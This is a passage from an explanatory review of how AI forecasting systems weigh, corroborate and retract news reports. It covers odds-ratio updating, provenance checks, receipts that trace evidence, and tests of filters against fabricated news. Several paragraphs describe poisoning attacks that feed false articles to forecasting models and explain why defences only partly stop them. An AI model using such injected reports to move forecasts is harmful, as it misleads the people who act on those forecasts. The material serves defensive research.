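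*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a format that would make such weights easy to change. It starts from a base probability and multiplies the odds by a separate ratio for each piece of evidence. The departure forecast starts at odds of 1 to 9, or 10%. A provisional ratio of 9 for the illness report raises it to 50%. If the government confirms the report, the system can increase the ratio to 13.5, which raises the forecast to 60%. If the newspaper retracts the report, the system can set the ratio to 1, which returns the forecast to 10%. Articles that repeat the same story must share a single ratio.

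Deciding how much weight to give a report is harder than applying that weight. When Zhang and Stadie asked models whether passages were fabricated, the models flagged the fabricated ones but also nearly half of the genuine news. In a rebuilt version of the AIA Forecaster, the supervisor identified a story's sources as weak but had no rule for acting on that. An operator could add one, such as a limit on the weight of any report without independent confirmation.

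The program should apply such a rule, because the model may not. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found that small open-weight models reacted almost identically to an article whether its label named a major news agency or an obscure website. They argue that systems need proof of origin, such as signed news feeds or verified web domains, and not just labels. Even a genuine Reuters story can repeat someone else's mistake, so the program also needs to record where each outlet got its information.

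*Track or Follow?* takes a stricter approach, using code to limit how far any text can move a trading position. A fixed limit would reduce the damage from a hoax but, like Murphy's discount on evidence, would also weaken the response to a true and decisive report. A limit that the program lifts after independent confirmation would suit breaking news better.

Lu and Zhang also tried making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median. This improved one small model's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222 on ordinary news, and it worked well against false reports when they were a minority of the articles. But in the first minutes after a real event, the true report may also be in the minority, and the median would not reflect it.

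Stronger protection has a similar drawback. Zhang and Stadie combined a filter for suspicious passages with separate forecasts from different parts of the news archive. The combination needed 48 model calls instead of one, discarded 39% of the genuine news, and still didn't stop every attack. A filter this strict might well reject the first accurate report of something as surprising as Maduro's capture.

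### Removing a report that turns out to be false

A system that acts on provisional reports has to be able to undo a report's influence on its forecasts if the report turns out to be false. Rerunning the forecasts without the false report may not be enough, because random variation between runs can hide the effect of removing it.

*Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) shows the problem on a larger scale. A Claude model read 300 summaries of cancer research and built a database of 24,381 facts, links and short overviews. When the database was built twice from the same documents, 29,475 items appeared in only one of the two versions. Leaving out the 61 papers that journals had retracted changed only 6,248 items, so their effect was too small to distinguish from the random variation.

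In Choudhary's solution, the model writes a "receipt" when it creates each item. The receipt lists alternative sets of evidence, each of which should be enough on its own to support the item. When a journal retracts a paper, a program removes the items that no longer have a complete set. This took 1 to 21 milliseconds and needed no model calls.

The receipts were accurate only when the model correctly reported its reasons. Receipts for overviews of several sentences were wrong about two thirds of the time, almost always because they kept content that had lost its support. When the model wrote a receipt for each sentence, between 88% and 100% were right. A forecaster should therefore probably record the evidence for each claim in its reasoning, rather than one list of sources for the whole forecast.

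A report usually changes a forecast without fully determining it. A receipt can identify the forecasts that relied on a false article, but a model or formula still has to calculate the new probabilities. Models can overreact at this step, as they did in Park and colleagues' retraction experiments. On one test of logical reasoning, accuracy was 63% on the initial questions but only 31% after retractions that left the original answer correct.

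The system also has to deal with everything it derived from the false report. For example, an agent may have noted that "the party is preparing for a new leader" and later used that note in another forecast. MemTX, a memory system described by Wang and colleagues, repairs such records when it retracts the belief behind them. A different team, also cited as Wang and colleagues, recommends in PACMI that systems keep the invalid records. An operator can then still find out why the forecasts moved on the day of the false report.

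### Tests in the first hours

No published study seems to have tested a method for repairing linked forecasts within hours of an event. The Bridgewater and FutureSearch tests both fixed each question's evidence at a single date. FutureSearch was leading Metaculus' Summer 2026 bot tournament when it announced its world model, but a tournament score doesn't isolate the effect of the repairs.

The closest experiments test other parts of the problem. Goel and colleagues' FutureSim replays news one day at a time, so it can't show what an agent would do between a report at 10:00 and a denial at 10:33. *Track or Follow?* compares a model's reading of company news with share prices around the event. The weekly correlation was 0.119 when the researchers measured returns around the announcement, but 0.023 when they started from the first trade after the article appeared. One reason was that 72% of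 the articles about earnings appeared after the company had filed its results. A system that reads such articles correctly may be reacting to news that traders already know.

A direct test would replay the first day of many events in steps of a few minutes and include reports that news organizations later withdrew. Researchers could run the same forecaster with and without repairs and score all the linked questions at every step. They could then measure how much faster the repairs spread good information from true reports, how far the repairs spread mistakes from withdrawn ones, and how long the repairs took to remove those mistakes.
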